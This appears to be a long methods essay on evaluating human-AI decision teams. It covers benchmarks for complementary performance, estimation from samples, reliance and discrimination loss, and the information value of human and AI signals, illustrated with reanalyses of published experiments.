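*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team may settle on a category that neither the human nor the AI proposed. Tasks with more than two options leave more room for this. On a four-option exam question, the human may say A, the AI may say B, and discussion may lead them to C, the correct answer. Researchers can check how much this matters by counting the final answers that match neither recommendation. If there are almost none, the adoption benchmark is a fair ceiling for how people actually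 worked, though the full-information figure still shows what they missed by working that way.

In their 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues used the wider scale to reanalyse an experiment by Groh and colleagues. In that experiment, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The score was 1 minus the squared error of the stated probability, so someone who always said 50% would get 0.75, the no-information baseline. The top of the scale was the score of an ideal agent that saw the human and AI judgements along with seven hand-labelled features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

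An ideal agent that saw only the AI's predictions would capture about 65% of the distance between the baseline and the benchmark. With only people's first answers it would capture about 15%, and with only their final, AI-assisted answers about 30%. So the final answers contained less than half as much useful information as the AI predictions that people had just seen. But seven features are a crude summary of a video, so the true benchmark may be higher and all three percentages lower.

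### Numerical estimates

The adoption benchmark works poorly for numerical estimates. If the AI values a house at $200,000 and the reviewer's first guess was $240,000, the reviewer may well settle on $215,000, which matches neither figure. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2024 paper. It also affects their reanalysis of an experiment in which people estimated the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested. Anyone who moved partway towards the AI's figure could, in principle, have beaten the benchmark.

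People's final answers often fall between their own first guess and the model's prediction, or at least away from both. In the house-price experiment in Guo and colleagues' 2025 paper, 421 people each priced 12 houses, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. In one group that saw the prediction without an explanation, three quarters of the final answers were more than 2.8% of the sale price away from the model's figure, and three quarters were more than 7% away from the person's first guess. At least half were therefore away from both by those margins.

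A compromise can also be better than either estimate. Suppose the AI is typically off by $10,000 and the human by $20,000. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, their errors are unrelated, and prices vary so much that the average price is no help. Measured in thousands of dollars, the AI's average squared error is 100 and the human's is 400. An agent that had to pick one would always pick the AI and score 100. The best mixture gives the AI 80% of the weight and the human 20%, for an average squared error of

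0.8² × 100 + 0.2² × 400 = 80.

A reviewer who weighted the two well would beat the adoption "ceiling" without any extra knowledge about any particular house. But weighting them equally would give 125, which is worse than copying the AI.

The result depends heavily on whether the errors are related. If the human and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.5, the 80:20 mixture has an average squared error of 112. The best mixture then gives the human no weight, even though the human is as accurate as before. Each adviser's accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate the best mixture, so the benchmark has to come from records of both advisers on the same cases.

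*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who overlook this kind of overlap and treat the AI's advice as independent evidence. Its model shows that such a person can be worse off with an informative AI than without one. The paper also gives the general formula for squared error. With no information, the best estimate is the average price, and the expected squared error is the variance of prices. With a signal, the best estimate is the average price of houses with that signal, and the expected squared error is the variance that remains among them. The value of the signal is the difference between the two variances. For numerical estimates, the researcher should use the full-information benchmark and report squared errors for the AI alone, the human alone and the best combination.

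### Estimating the benchmark from a sample

The frequencies in the 1,000 cases are exact because the cases are invented. A real study has only a sample, and the simplest approach is to treat it as if it were the whole population. Statisticians call the frequencies found in a sample the empirical distribution. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Score every case twice, once with the AI's answer and once with the human's first answer. Average each set of scores. The higher average is the baseline.
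2. Sort the cases into piles, so that all the cases in a pile have the same features and the same two recommendations.
3. In each pile, choose the adviser with the higher average score.
4. Apply those choices to every case and average the scores. The result is the adoption benchmark.

For the full-information benchmark, step 3 considers every available action.

This works well when there are a few large piles. It fails with one-off signals such as text or images, because each pile then holds a single case and the "best" adviser is whichever one happened to be right. For the 1,000 cases, the estimated adoption benchmark would be 0.90, the same as the hindsight figure, and the full-information benchmark would be a perfect 1.00. The rule is overfitted, meaning that it fits the accidents of the sample and wouldn't work on new cases.

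Small piles cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose there were no useful feature, so the AI had a two-in-three chance of being right in every disagreement. If a researcher sorted the 300 disagreements by surname into 100 piles of three, the human would be right more often than the AI in about 26 piles by luck. Following whoever was right more often in each pile would seem to get about 233 disagreements right instead of 200. That false gain of 0.033 is nearly as large as the real gain of 0.04 in the worked example. With ten piles of 30, the false gain would average less than one case.

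Guo and colleagues therefore treat the estimate from ungrouped signals as an upper bound. To get a lower bound, they group similar signals using k-means, a method that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters. An ideal agent who can read the full text could always ignore the details and act on the group alone, so its true score can't be lower than that of the best rule for the groups. Very broad groups hide useful differences and make the lower bound too loose, while very narrow ones bring the overfitting back.

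Cross-validation helps find the right number of groups. The researcher splits the cases at random, uses one part to learn which adviser to follow in each group, and scores those choices on the other part, usually repeating this with several splits. As the groups get narrower, the score on the first part keeps rising, but the score on the second eventually stops improving. In the paper on explanations, Guo and colleagues try different numbers of groups and accept a number only if the two scores differ by less than 0.01.

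That tolerance is reasonable in their chest X-ray example, where the X-rays and other patient information are worth about 0.12 to an ideal agent. In the running example it would be a quarter of Δ, so reporting only the score on unseen cases would be safer there. All decisions about the same case should stay in the same part, or the rule will be tested on cases whose outcomes were used to fit it. A researcher who tries many groupings should score the best one on a third set of cases that wasn't used to choose it.

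Researchers can estimate the benchmark without clusters, because any rule that uses only the available signals and does well on unseen cases shows that an ideal agent could do at least as well. Guo and colleagues also train models to predict the state from the signals, then take the best action for each prediction. This requires well-calibrated predictions, meaning that about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out positive. The choice of model can change the result a lot. When they estimated the value of the same chest X-ray information in three ways, linear regression gave 0.086, a neural network 0.076 and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, 0.108. The neural network made the most accurate predictions but gave the lowest value, so trying several models and reporting the spread is safer than relying on the most accurate one.

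A grouped benchmark is also no longer an upper limit on performance if reviewers saw the ungrouped signals. Guo and colleagues recommend showing participants the grouped version, but that is hardly practical with X-rays or loan files. If reviewers see the full file and beat the grouped benchmark, the most likely explanations are luck and useful details lost in the grouping.

### Bootstrap intervals

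All these figures are estimates and need a margin of error, which is usually calculated with the bootstrap. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the recorded cases, allowing repeats, recalculates the figures, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each figure form its 95% confidence interval.

Researchers should calculate the interval for the difference, Δ, directly rather than compare the intervals for the baseline and the adoption benchmark, because both figures come from the same cases and tend to rise and fall together. If the 1,000 cases were a random sample, the interval would run from about 0.775 to 0.825 for the baseline and from about 0.817 to 0.863 for the benchmark. These intervals overlap slightly, but the bootstrap interval for Δ runs from about 0.02 to 0.06, which excludes zero.

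Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so resampling single decisions can make the confidence interval too narrow. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* resamples whole participants instead. When many people judge the same few cases, the cases need resampling too.

In the 2024 paper, Guo and colleagues estimate the joint distribution once and reuse it in every bootstrap resample, so the ideal agent always follows the same adviser for a given signal. The interval therefore leaves out uncertainty about which adviser is better. This hardly matters for the unusual cases above, where the human leads by 70 to 30, but it would matter in a group where the human led by 6 to 5. To include that uncertainty, the researcher has to repeat the grouping and the learning in every resample, keeping copies of the same case on the same side of each split.

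The bootstrap also does not correct overfitting. An estimate of 0.90 from one-case piles would have a bootstrap interval of about 0.88 to 0.92, entirely above the true value of 0.84.

### When the two bounds lie far apart

With rich signals, the bounds may be too far apart to estimate the benchmark precisely. In the data from Xu and colleagues, the rule using confidence gives a lower estimate of 69.3%, and hindsight gives an upper limit of 77.8%. The AI alone reaches 68.9%, so an ideal agent choosing between the two answers might gain anywhere from about 0.4 to 8.9 percentage points.

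Evaluators should report both bounds with their intervals, explain how the grouping worked, and draw only conclusions that hold at both bounds. There is no particular reason to think the midpoint is correct. The share of the available gain that a reviewer captures is especially sensitive to the benchmark. If the baseline is 0.80 and the reviewer scores 0.82, that share is two thirds with a benchmark of 0.83, but only a fifth with a benchmark of 0.90.

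One bound is sometimes enough. If even the upper bound is barely above the baseline, as in the experiment on fake hotel reviews, any reviewer can add little, however the researcher groups the signals. If the lower bound is well above what reviewers achieved, they have room to improve. Guo and colleagues found this in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with questions from a law school admission test. The teams beat the better-alone baseline but fell well short of the benchmark under both estimates.

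If neither applies, the researcher can still compare the reviewer with the baseline, because the baseline involves no grouping. To narrow the bounds, the researcher needs more cases of each kind, or a few features that experts label by hand because they expect those features to separate the AI's good answers from its bad ones. The researcher should choose these features in advance, since a search through hundreds will turn up some that seem to work by chance.

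## Finding out why a reviewer falls short

The reviewer in the running example gets 784 cases right, 56 fewer than an ideal agent choosing between the same two answers. To explain the gap, a researcher has to look at what the reviewer did when their first judgement differed from the AI's recommendation. Suppose the reviewer followed the AI in 160 of the 200 routine disagreements and 70 of the 100 unusual ones, and that within each group these choices were unrelated to which answer was right.

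The AI is right in 85% of the routine disagreements, so the reviewer gets 160 × 0.85 + 40 × 0.15 = 142 of those right. The AI is right in only 30% of the unusual ones, so the reviewer gets 70 × 0.30 + 30 × 0.70 = 42 of those right. Adding the 600 cases in which both were right from the start gives 784 correct decisions.

Whether this reviewer relies on the AI too much or too little depends on what counts as appropriate reliance, and researchers use two different definitions.

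### Judging reliance by outcomes

Under the more common definition, reliance is appropriate when people accept advice that turns out right and reject advice that turns out wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, still defines the terms this way. In the 300 disagreements, the counts are:

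| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer followed the AI | 157 | 73 |
| Reviewer kept their own answer | 43 | 27 |

The reviewer's results seem to suggest opposite remedies. The reviewer accepted wrong advice more often (73 times) than they rejected right advice (43 times), which looks like over-reliance and suggests following the AI less. But the team also scored below the AI, and the reviewer would have got 800 right by accepting every recommendation. Following the AI more therefore seems to be the remedy, as if the problem were under-reliance.

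Guo and colleagues point out this contradiction in published studies. Human-AI teams do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people trust it too little, yet most of the lost accuracy comes from people accepting its mistakes. Both can be true because the AI is right more often than it is wrong. If the reviewer in the example always followed the AI, they would accept 27 more wrong recommendations but stop rejecting 43 right ones, for a net gain of 16.

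The count of over-reliance grows further if the researcher includes cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares three labelling schemes. The traditional scheme counts any wrong final answer that matches the AI's as over-reliance. Here, that adds the 100 cases that the reviewer and the AI both got wrong from the start, bringing the total to 173. The reviewer would have made those 100 mistakes without the AI. A scheme by Schemmer and colleagues leaves such cases unlabelled, while one by Cabitza and colleagues calls them "detrimental reliance". Leaving them out seems right, because agreement alone is not evidence of reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) point out.

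Even a careful count by outcomes can mislead, because people can score higher without getting better at spotting mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, explanations, or both. "Appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the richest.

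| | Overall advice only | Separate advice and explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| "Appropriate reliance" | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the richer display followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the gap between those two rates hardly changed. The measure went up because following this AI more often improves results. Someone who copied it every time without looking at the cases would have reached 75%.

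### Judging reliance by what people could know

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the common definition of appropriate reliance "outcome-graded" and illustrates its flaw with an example. A bank receives two identical loan applications, and the AI recommends approving both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded definition, following the AI was appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told them apart beforehand.

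Under their alternative, "strategy-graded" reliance, it is appropriate to follow the AI when its expected performance is better than the person's own, and to reject its advice otherwise. The ideal agent does this, yet an outcome-graded count would still include 60 errors among its choices in the 300 disagreements. The agent accepted wrong advice in 30 routine cases and rejected right advice in 30 unusual ones.

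Two people can also both have perfect outcome-graded reliance and perform very differently. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people see at once whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, both accept its advice exactly when it is right. With the AI, Avery's expected accuracy is 82% and Blake's is 55%.

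The strategy-graded definition doesn't settle what information the expectation should use, a question Fok and Weld raise themselves. In the running example, someone who knows only the two track records should follow the AI in all 300 disagreements, while someone who also knows how the AI performs on unusual cases should follow it in 200. The actual reviewer followed it in 230, which is too few by the first standard and too many by the second. The contradiction therefore returns unless the researcher specifies what the reviewer could have known, which is another reason to list the signals before the study starts.

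Outcome-graded measures are simpler, since they require no estimate of what anyone could have known. The two definitions coincide where a person can check an answer for certain, as with a proposed route through a maze, because following wrong advice is then an avoidable mistake. They differ in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where some errors are unavoidable.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

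Guo and colleagues turn the strategy-graded idea into something a researcher can calculate. They start with the reliance level, which is how often the reviewer follows the AI when the AI's recommendation A differs from the reviewer's own first judgement H:

γ = Pr(final answer = A | A ≠ H)

Here the reviewer's reliance level is 230/300, or about 77%, and the ideal agent's is 200/300, or about 67%, so by this definition the reviewer over-relies on the AI. But the difference of 10 percentage points doesn't measure how much the over-reliance lowers the score. If both advisers were guessing, for example, every reliance level would produce the same score.

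To find the cost, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal agent that must follow the AI exactly as often as the reviewer did but may choose the cases. It ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the human's, then follows the AI from the top of the list until it has used up its quota. Its expected payoff is Rᵐ(γ), where the m stands for "mis-reliant". In the running example, the quota is 230. The agent uses 200 on the routine disagreements and has to spend the other 30 on unusual ones, so it gets

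600 + 200 × 0.85 + 30 × 0.30 + 70 × 0.70 = 828

right.

| Decision-maker | Routine cases: followed AI | Unusual cases: followed AI | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | 200 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 840 |
| Ideal agent held to the reviewer's reliance level | 200 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 828 |
| Always follow the AI | 200 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 800 |
| Reviewer | 160 of 200 | 70 of 100 | 784 |

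The constrained agent divides the shortfall of 56 into two parts. The ideal agent loses 12 right answers by having to follow the AI too often, and the reviewer loses another 44 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each part by Δ, which is 0.04 here. With B for the reviewer's actual expected payoff:

- **Reliance loss** = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ = (0.840 − 0.828) / 0.04 = 0.3
- **Discrimination loss** = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ = (0.828 − 0.784) / 0.04 = 1.1

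The losses add up to 1.4. A sum of 1 would mean the reviewer had lost everything that choosing case by case could add, leaving the team level with the AI alone. The extra 0.4 puts the team below that baseline by 0.4 × 40 = 16 right answers.

Relying on the AI too little can lose a different number of correct decisions than relying on it too much by the same amount. If the reviewer had followed the AI in 170 disagreements, 30 too few, the constrained agent would have had to side with the human in 30 routine cases, where the AI is right far more often. It would have got 819 cases right, 21 fewer than at the best reliance level. Following the AI 30 times too often loses only 12 correct decisions, because the human's advantage in unusual cases is smaller than the AI's advantage in routine ones.

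The reviewer has a little skill at choosing when to follow the AI. Someone who followed it in 230 disagreements picked at random would get about 777 cases right on average. The reviewer gets 7 more because they follow the AI more often in routine cases (80%) than in unusual ones (70%). Perfect selection at the same reliance level would have added 51 to the random average.

The diagnosis can depend on whether the researcher constrains the ideal agent separately for each person, as Guo and colleagues do. Suppose two reviewers each decide the 1,000 cases, one always following the AI and the other never following it. They average 750 right answers, and neither chooses between cases, so the whole shortfall of 90 is reliance loss. If the researcher pools them, they look like one reviewer with a reliance level of 50%. An ideal agent at that level would get 805 right, so 55 of the 90 would appear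 as discrimination loss. A manager who saw only the pooled figures might buy training in spotting the AI's errors for two people who need to change their habit of always or never following it.

Overfitting affects the constrained benchmark as well as the ordinary one. An agent with hindsight that had to follow the AI in 230 disagreements would follow it in all 200 where the AI was right and get 870 cases right. The reviewer would then seem to have lost 86 right answers through poor discrimination, nearly twice the true figure.

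The third complication arises when reviewers reject an answer that both they and the AI gave. If this reviewer caught 30 shared mistakes, their score would rise to 814 and the calculated discrimination loss would fall from 1.1 to 0.35, even though they would still choose just as badly between their own answers and the AI's. Scoring the disagreements separately avoids this distortion.

### Three experiments re-examined

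Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments. All participants in two of them, and half in the third, saw the AI's advice before answering, so there was no first judgement to compare with the final one. The reanalysis instead uses a draw from the distribution of people's answers to the same item as the first judgement. A participant who would have reached the AI's answer anyway can therefore count as having followed it, which makes the estimated reliance levels less certain than the scores.

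Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones that crowdworkers had invented. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Participants without help were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose to 61.9% when they saw the AI's answer, to 72.5% when they saw the answer with the words that most influenced it highlighted, and to 74.6% when they saw the answer along with the AI's accuracy.

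Lai and Tan concluded that stronger forms of help led to more trust and better decisions. In the reanalysis, however, participants in every condition scored below the better-alone baseline, and so did an ideal agent that relied on the AI as often as they did. Participants overrode the AI so often that they could not have matched its accuracy however well they chose which cases to override. The ordinary benchmark was also barely above the baseline, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementary performance, though it can show what makes people follow an AI that is more accurate than they are.

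Guo and colleagues also compare the display with highlighted words to the one with the accuracy figure. Reliance loss was similar in both, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy figure, which they suggest helped people recognise when the AI was the better guide. Lai and Tan's data offer some support for this, since people shown the figure followed right advice significantly more often than wrong advice. The mechanism is unclear, because the figure was the same for every review and people couldn't have used it alone to work out which answers to doubt. Perhaps it led them to override the AI only on the reviews they felt surest about. Because Δ is so small here, the normalised losses make a difference of about two percentage points in accuracy look bigger than it is.

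**Law school admission questions.** In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) wanted people and the AI to have a chance to help each other, so they chose 20 logical-reasoning questions on which the AI scored 65%, close to the 67% that people had scored in a pilot. About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

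Every assisted group was more accurate than both the AI alone and people alone. People shown only the AI's answer and confidence score were about 20% more accurate, in relative terms, than people working alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues concluded that they encouraged people to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

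The reanalysis shows that nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss, meaning that people followed the AI on the wrong questions. People in every condition also followed it slightly more often than the ideal agent would have, but this excess trust lowered their scores very little. An ideal agent held to the same reliance levels would have scored almost as well as an unconstrained one. Teaching people to be more sceptical in general would therefore have addressed the smaller problem.

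The way Bansal and colleagues obtained the explanations may partly account for this. Explanations for the correct answers came from a test-preparation book, and the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at similar length. The explanations for right and wrong recommendations therefore read much alike, and participants had little chance of using the text to tell them apart without solving the question.

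The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than its direction. Everyone answered the same 20 questions, and the AI was wrong on only seven of them, so the benchmark is prone to overfitting. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with grouped signals, but they report splitting the data at random. If the split put answers to the same question on both sides, even their lower estimate of the benchmark would be too high for new questions.

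In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested whether people are more influenced by an AI if they see its estimate before forming their own view. The 531 participants read short profiles of offenders from Pennsylvania. For each profile, they gave a probability of re-arrest within three years and a yes-or-no prediction. They practised on 14 profiles with feedback, then judged 25 more with the AI's estimate. About half saw the estimate immediately, and the rest gave their own answers first and could revise them after seeing it.

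Final accuracy was almost identical for people who saw the estimate immediately (57.4%) and people who answered first (57.6%). The AI was right about 66% of the time. Since 42% of the offenders in the sample were re-arrested, always predicting no re-arrest would have been right 58% of the time, slightly more often than either group.

Guo and colleagues found that although the groups' scores matched, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have moved their overall use of the AI closer to the best level without helping them tell which estimates to trust. They also did better relative to their baseline and benchmark, both of which differed between the groups.

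This is the weakest of the three results. The group that saw the estimate immediately gave no first answers on those 25 profiles, so its reliance level depends entirely on modelled first answers. The appendix repeats the analysis with grouped signals but describes the opposite effect, with lower reliance loss in the group that saw the estimate immediately. This may be a wording error, because the two analyses agree according to the main text. Even so, it would be unwise to redesign a court's procedure based on this result.

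Reliance can be measured directly in the group that answered first. Their yes-or-no answers matched the AI's in 61.7% of cases before they saw its estimate and in 65.4% afterwards, and they changed 10.2% of their answers. So about 7% of all answers moved to the AI's side and about 3% moved away from it. People switched in only about 18% of the cases where they had first disagreed with the AI. One reason may be that the display showed the AI's probability but not a "yes" or "no".

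Some of the participants' errors were unrelated to when they used the AI. In about a quarter of the cases where they put the probability of re-arrest below 50%, they still predicted re-arrest. With equal penalties for both kinds of mistake, that is the wrong choice given their own estimate. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that participants were better at estimating probabilities than at making yes-or-no predictions. Asking for both a probability and a decision will reveal this kind of error, which is not visible when the shortfall is split into reliance loss and discrimination loss.

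### Choosing a remedy

A large reliance loss suggests that reviewers misjudge the AI's overall accuracy. The simplest remedy is to tell them its accuracy on cases like theirs, but the wording matters. In extra conditions of their experiment, Lai and Tan told participants that the AI's accuracy was only 50%, and participants still followed it more than when they had no figure. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of the effect. Even a low accuracy figure can therefore increase reliance on the AI, so an organisation should check what its reviewers do after seeing one.

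Reducing discrimination loss requires information that differs from case to case. Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that show when the AI tends to be right, instead of the usual ones that show which features influenced its answer. In the running example, the reviewer could see a note that the AI is right in only 30% of disagreements about unusual cases. Guo and colleagues also point out that people can choose badly by misjudging either the AI's chance of being right or their own. A reviewer who underestimates their skill with irregular incomes needs to see their own record on such applications, and more information about the AI might not help.

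Sometimes people have the information but don't use it. For these cases, Guo and colleagues mention better incentives, clearer displays and "cognitive forcing", or procedures that make people think before they accept advice, such as requiring them to give their own answer first.

Bansal and colleagues tried to improve discrimination with an "adaptive" display. It explained only the AI's top answer when the AI's confidence was high, but also explained the runner-up when confidence was low. People became less likely to agree with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons. The display didn't flag mistakes the AI made with high confidence, and people who rejected a doubtful answer still had to find the right one, which on a four-option question means choosing among the other three.

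Guo and colleagues caution that, in practice, a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other. The running example shows how much this can matter:

| What changes | Routine cases: followed AI | Unusual cases: followed AI | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | 70 | 784 |
| Reviewer follows the AI less in all kinds of case | 139 | 61 | 773 |
| Reviewer follows the AI less only in unusual cases | 160 | 40 | 796 |
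| Reviewer learns where the AI is weak | 180 | 30 | 814 |

The second row describes a reviewer who hears that they rely on the AI too much and cuts back evenly across cases. Their reliance level now matches the ideal agent's, 200 out of 300, so their reliance loss is zero. But they get 11 fewer cases right, because most of the advice they stopped taking was good. In the third row, the reviewer makes the same total cut entirely in unusual cases and gets 12 more right.

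In the last row, the reviewer learns that the AI is weak in unusual cases and acts on most of that knowledge. Discrimination loss falls from 1.1 to 0.55 and reliance loss from 0.3 to 0.1, although nobody has told the reviewer to follow the AI less. The figures in these rows are invented, but they illustrate why it makes sense to tackle discrimination first when it accounts for most of the shortfall. If discrimination can't be improved, the reviewer in this example would do better to follow the AI every time, which gets 800 right, than to aim for the ideal reliance level without knowing which cases to follow it in.

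## Measuring what the human knows that the AI does not

In the running example, an ideal agent choosing between the two answers gets 840 cases right, 40 more than the AI alone. It needs the human's answers and some way to tell unusual cases from routine ones. An organisation that wants those 40 extra right answers has to know how much each of the two inputs contributes. Guo and colleagues (2025) measure the value of a signal by how much it adds to a decision that someone has already made.

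Let D be the existing decision, which can be the AI's recommendation, the human's unaided answer or the team's final answer. Let V be the new signal, or several signals together. R(…) is the ideal agent's expected payoff when it sees only the signals in the brackets and may take any action. The complementary information value of V is then

R(D, V) − R(D).

The ideal agent treats D as evidence rather than simply copying it. If someone's yes-or-no answers are right only 30% of the time, the agent gives the opposite answer and is right 70% of the time. Complementary information value therefore excludes anything the agent could gain just by correcting a consistent error in D.

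A signal's value depends on which decision the ideal agent already has. In the running example, the unaided human scores 0.70, and adding the AI's answer raises the ideal agent's score to 0.80, so the AI's answer has a value of 0.10. Adding the human's answer to the AI's leaves the score at 0.80, so the human's answer has a value of zero. A value of zero can mean either that the signal is irrelevant or that the existing decision, D, already reflects the same information.

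Guo and colleagues estimate the value from recorded cases as follows:

1. Train one model to predict the state from D alone.
2. Train a second model to predict the state from D and V together.
3. For each case, find the action with the highest expected payoff according to each model's probabilities.
4. Score both actions against what actually happened, and average the difference.

As with the benchmarks, the scoring should use unseen cases and the models should be well calibrated. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Guo and colleagues prove that poor calibration can make the estimate too low by at most twice the second model's average calibration error. If that error is 0.02, the estimate could miss a gain of 0.04, which is the most the reviewer could add in the running example.

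### Signals that are worthless on their own

So far, the example has divided only the disagreements into routine and unusual cases. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cases are unusual, and that the AI is right in 100 of those 200. Suppose also that each adviser is equally reliable when answering "yes" and when answering "no".

| Kind of case | Cases | AI right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, advisers agree | 600 | 530 | 530 |
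| Routine, advisers disagree | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Unusual, advisers agree | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Unusual, advisers disagree | 100 | 30 | 70 |

An agent that sees only the AI's answer follows it and gets 800 cases right. As before, adding the human's answer doesn't change this total. Adding the case type instead doesn't change it either, because the agent still follows the AI in routine cases, and in unusual cases it does equally well by following the AI or reversing its answer. Only an agent that sees all three can side with the human when the human and the AI disagree in unusual cases, which raises the total to 840.

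A researcher who tested the two signals separately would conclude that both were useless. The human's answers are worth 0.04, but only to someone who knows when to use them. That knowledge doesn't have to come from the reviewer, since software could flag the unusual cases.

Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are unrelated. A warning from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. Warnings from both raise it to 83.1%.

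*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) divides the credit between signals like these using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what a signal adds over every order in which the signals could arrive. In the running example, the first signal to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 0.04, so each gets 0.02. The method can only credit recorded signals.

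The zeros in the example also depend on scoring answers as right or wrong. If the agent instead states a probability and its payoff is 1 minus the squared error, the human's answer alone is worth about 0.008, because the AI is right 86% of the time when the human agrees with it and 67% when the human disagrees. The case type alone is worth about 0.023, and the two together are worth about 0.031.

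Guo and colleagues also calculate the value of particular signals, averaging only over the cases in which they occur. In the example, the human's answer combined with the case type is worth 0.2 in unusual cases and nothing in routine ones. Unusual cases are a fifth of the total, so the overall value is 0.04. The separate values are more useful to a manager than the overall one, because they show which cases are worth paying someone to review.

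### Testing for human expertise

A reviewer sometimes knows things that nobody has recorded, such as something a patient said to a doctor. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that can detect such knowledge without identifying it.

The researchers applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They compared physicians' decisions about whether to admit each patient with a standard risk score based on nine facts, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. They counted a decision as right if the physician admitted a patient who later had a bad outcome or sent home one who did not. Bad outcomes included needing urgent treatment or dying within 30 days.

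By this standard, the physicians were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and still caught 98% of bad outcomes, compared with 99% for the physicians. Following the score therefore looks better, and a hospital that considered only accuracy might see no use for the physicians' judgement.

The test pairs patients who have identical values for all nine facts, then swaps the physicians' decisions within each pair. If the decisions reflected nothing useful beyond those facts, a swap would be as likely to remove errors as to create them. Among 1,000 identical pairs, swapping would have created errors in 42 and removed them in 2. Swapping would not have changed the number of errors in the other 956, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome.

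Chance would produce a result this lopsided less than once in 1,000 times, so the physicians almost certainly knew something useful that the score left out. They may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners. But the effect is modest. The physicians got about 40 more patients right out of 2,000 than if the same decisions had been assigned at random within each pair.

The test only compares physicians with what anyone could predict from the nine facts, so an algorithm with access to more of the patient's record might have the same information as the physicians. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. That is questionable here because being in hospital may make urgent treatment more likely, although a different specialist usually decided on that treatment. With many features, the test becomes impractical because hardly any two patients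 are alike.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, address that last problem by grouping cases that none of a set of algorithms can tell apart, then checking whether human judgement is informative within each group. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms and three radiologists to look for a partly or fully collapsed lung. The radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well overall. But in a group of 148 patients (29.6% of the total), every algorithm predicted a collapsed lung, while the radiologists correctly ruled it out for some of them.

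Alur and colleagues report that all three radiologists outperformed every algorithm in this group. They measure performance by the correlation between answers and the truth, which is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer. The radiologists' advantage is less clear if we count right answers instead. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so answering "yes" every time was right 106 times. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times.

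The radiologists' answers were still informative. Patients had the condition 79% of the time when the first radiologist said "yes" and 49% of the time when that radiologist said "no". But if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, "no" is only barely the better answer at 49%. If missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm, the ideal agent would say "yes" regardless, and the radiologist's answer would have no value. If a missed case counts as a loss of 1 and a false alarm as a loss of 2, following the first radiologist would reduce the total loss from 84 to 65. A test for expertise can therefore justify looking further, but the organisation still has to calculate what the expertise is worth for its own decision.

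### What each side contributes in X-rays and deepfakes

Guo and colleagues applied their measure to a larger set of chest X-rays, testing how much five image-recognition models added to radiologists' written reports and how much the reports added to the models. They used blood tests to establish whether each patient had a heart problem. On 12,229 X-rays set aside for testing, each model added at least 20% of the total available value to what the reports already contained. The reports also added some value to every model. A Vision Transformer added slightly more than the other models and kept its lead under every payoff rule tested.

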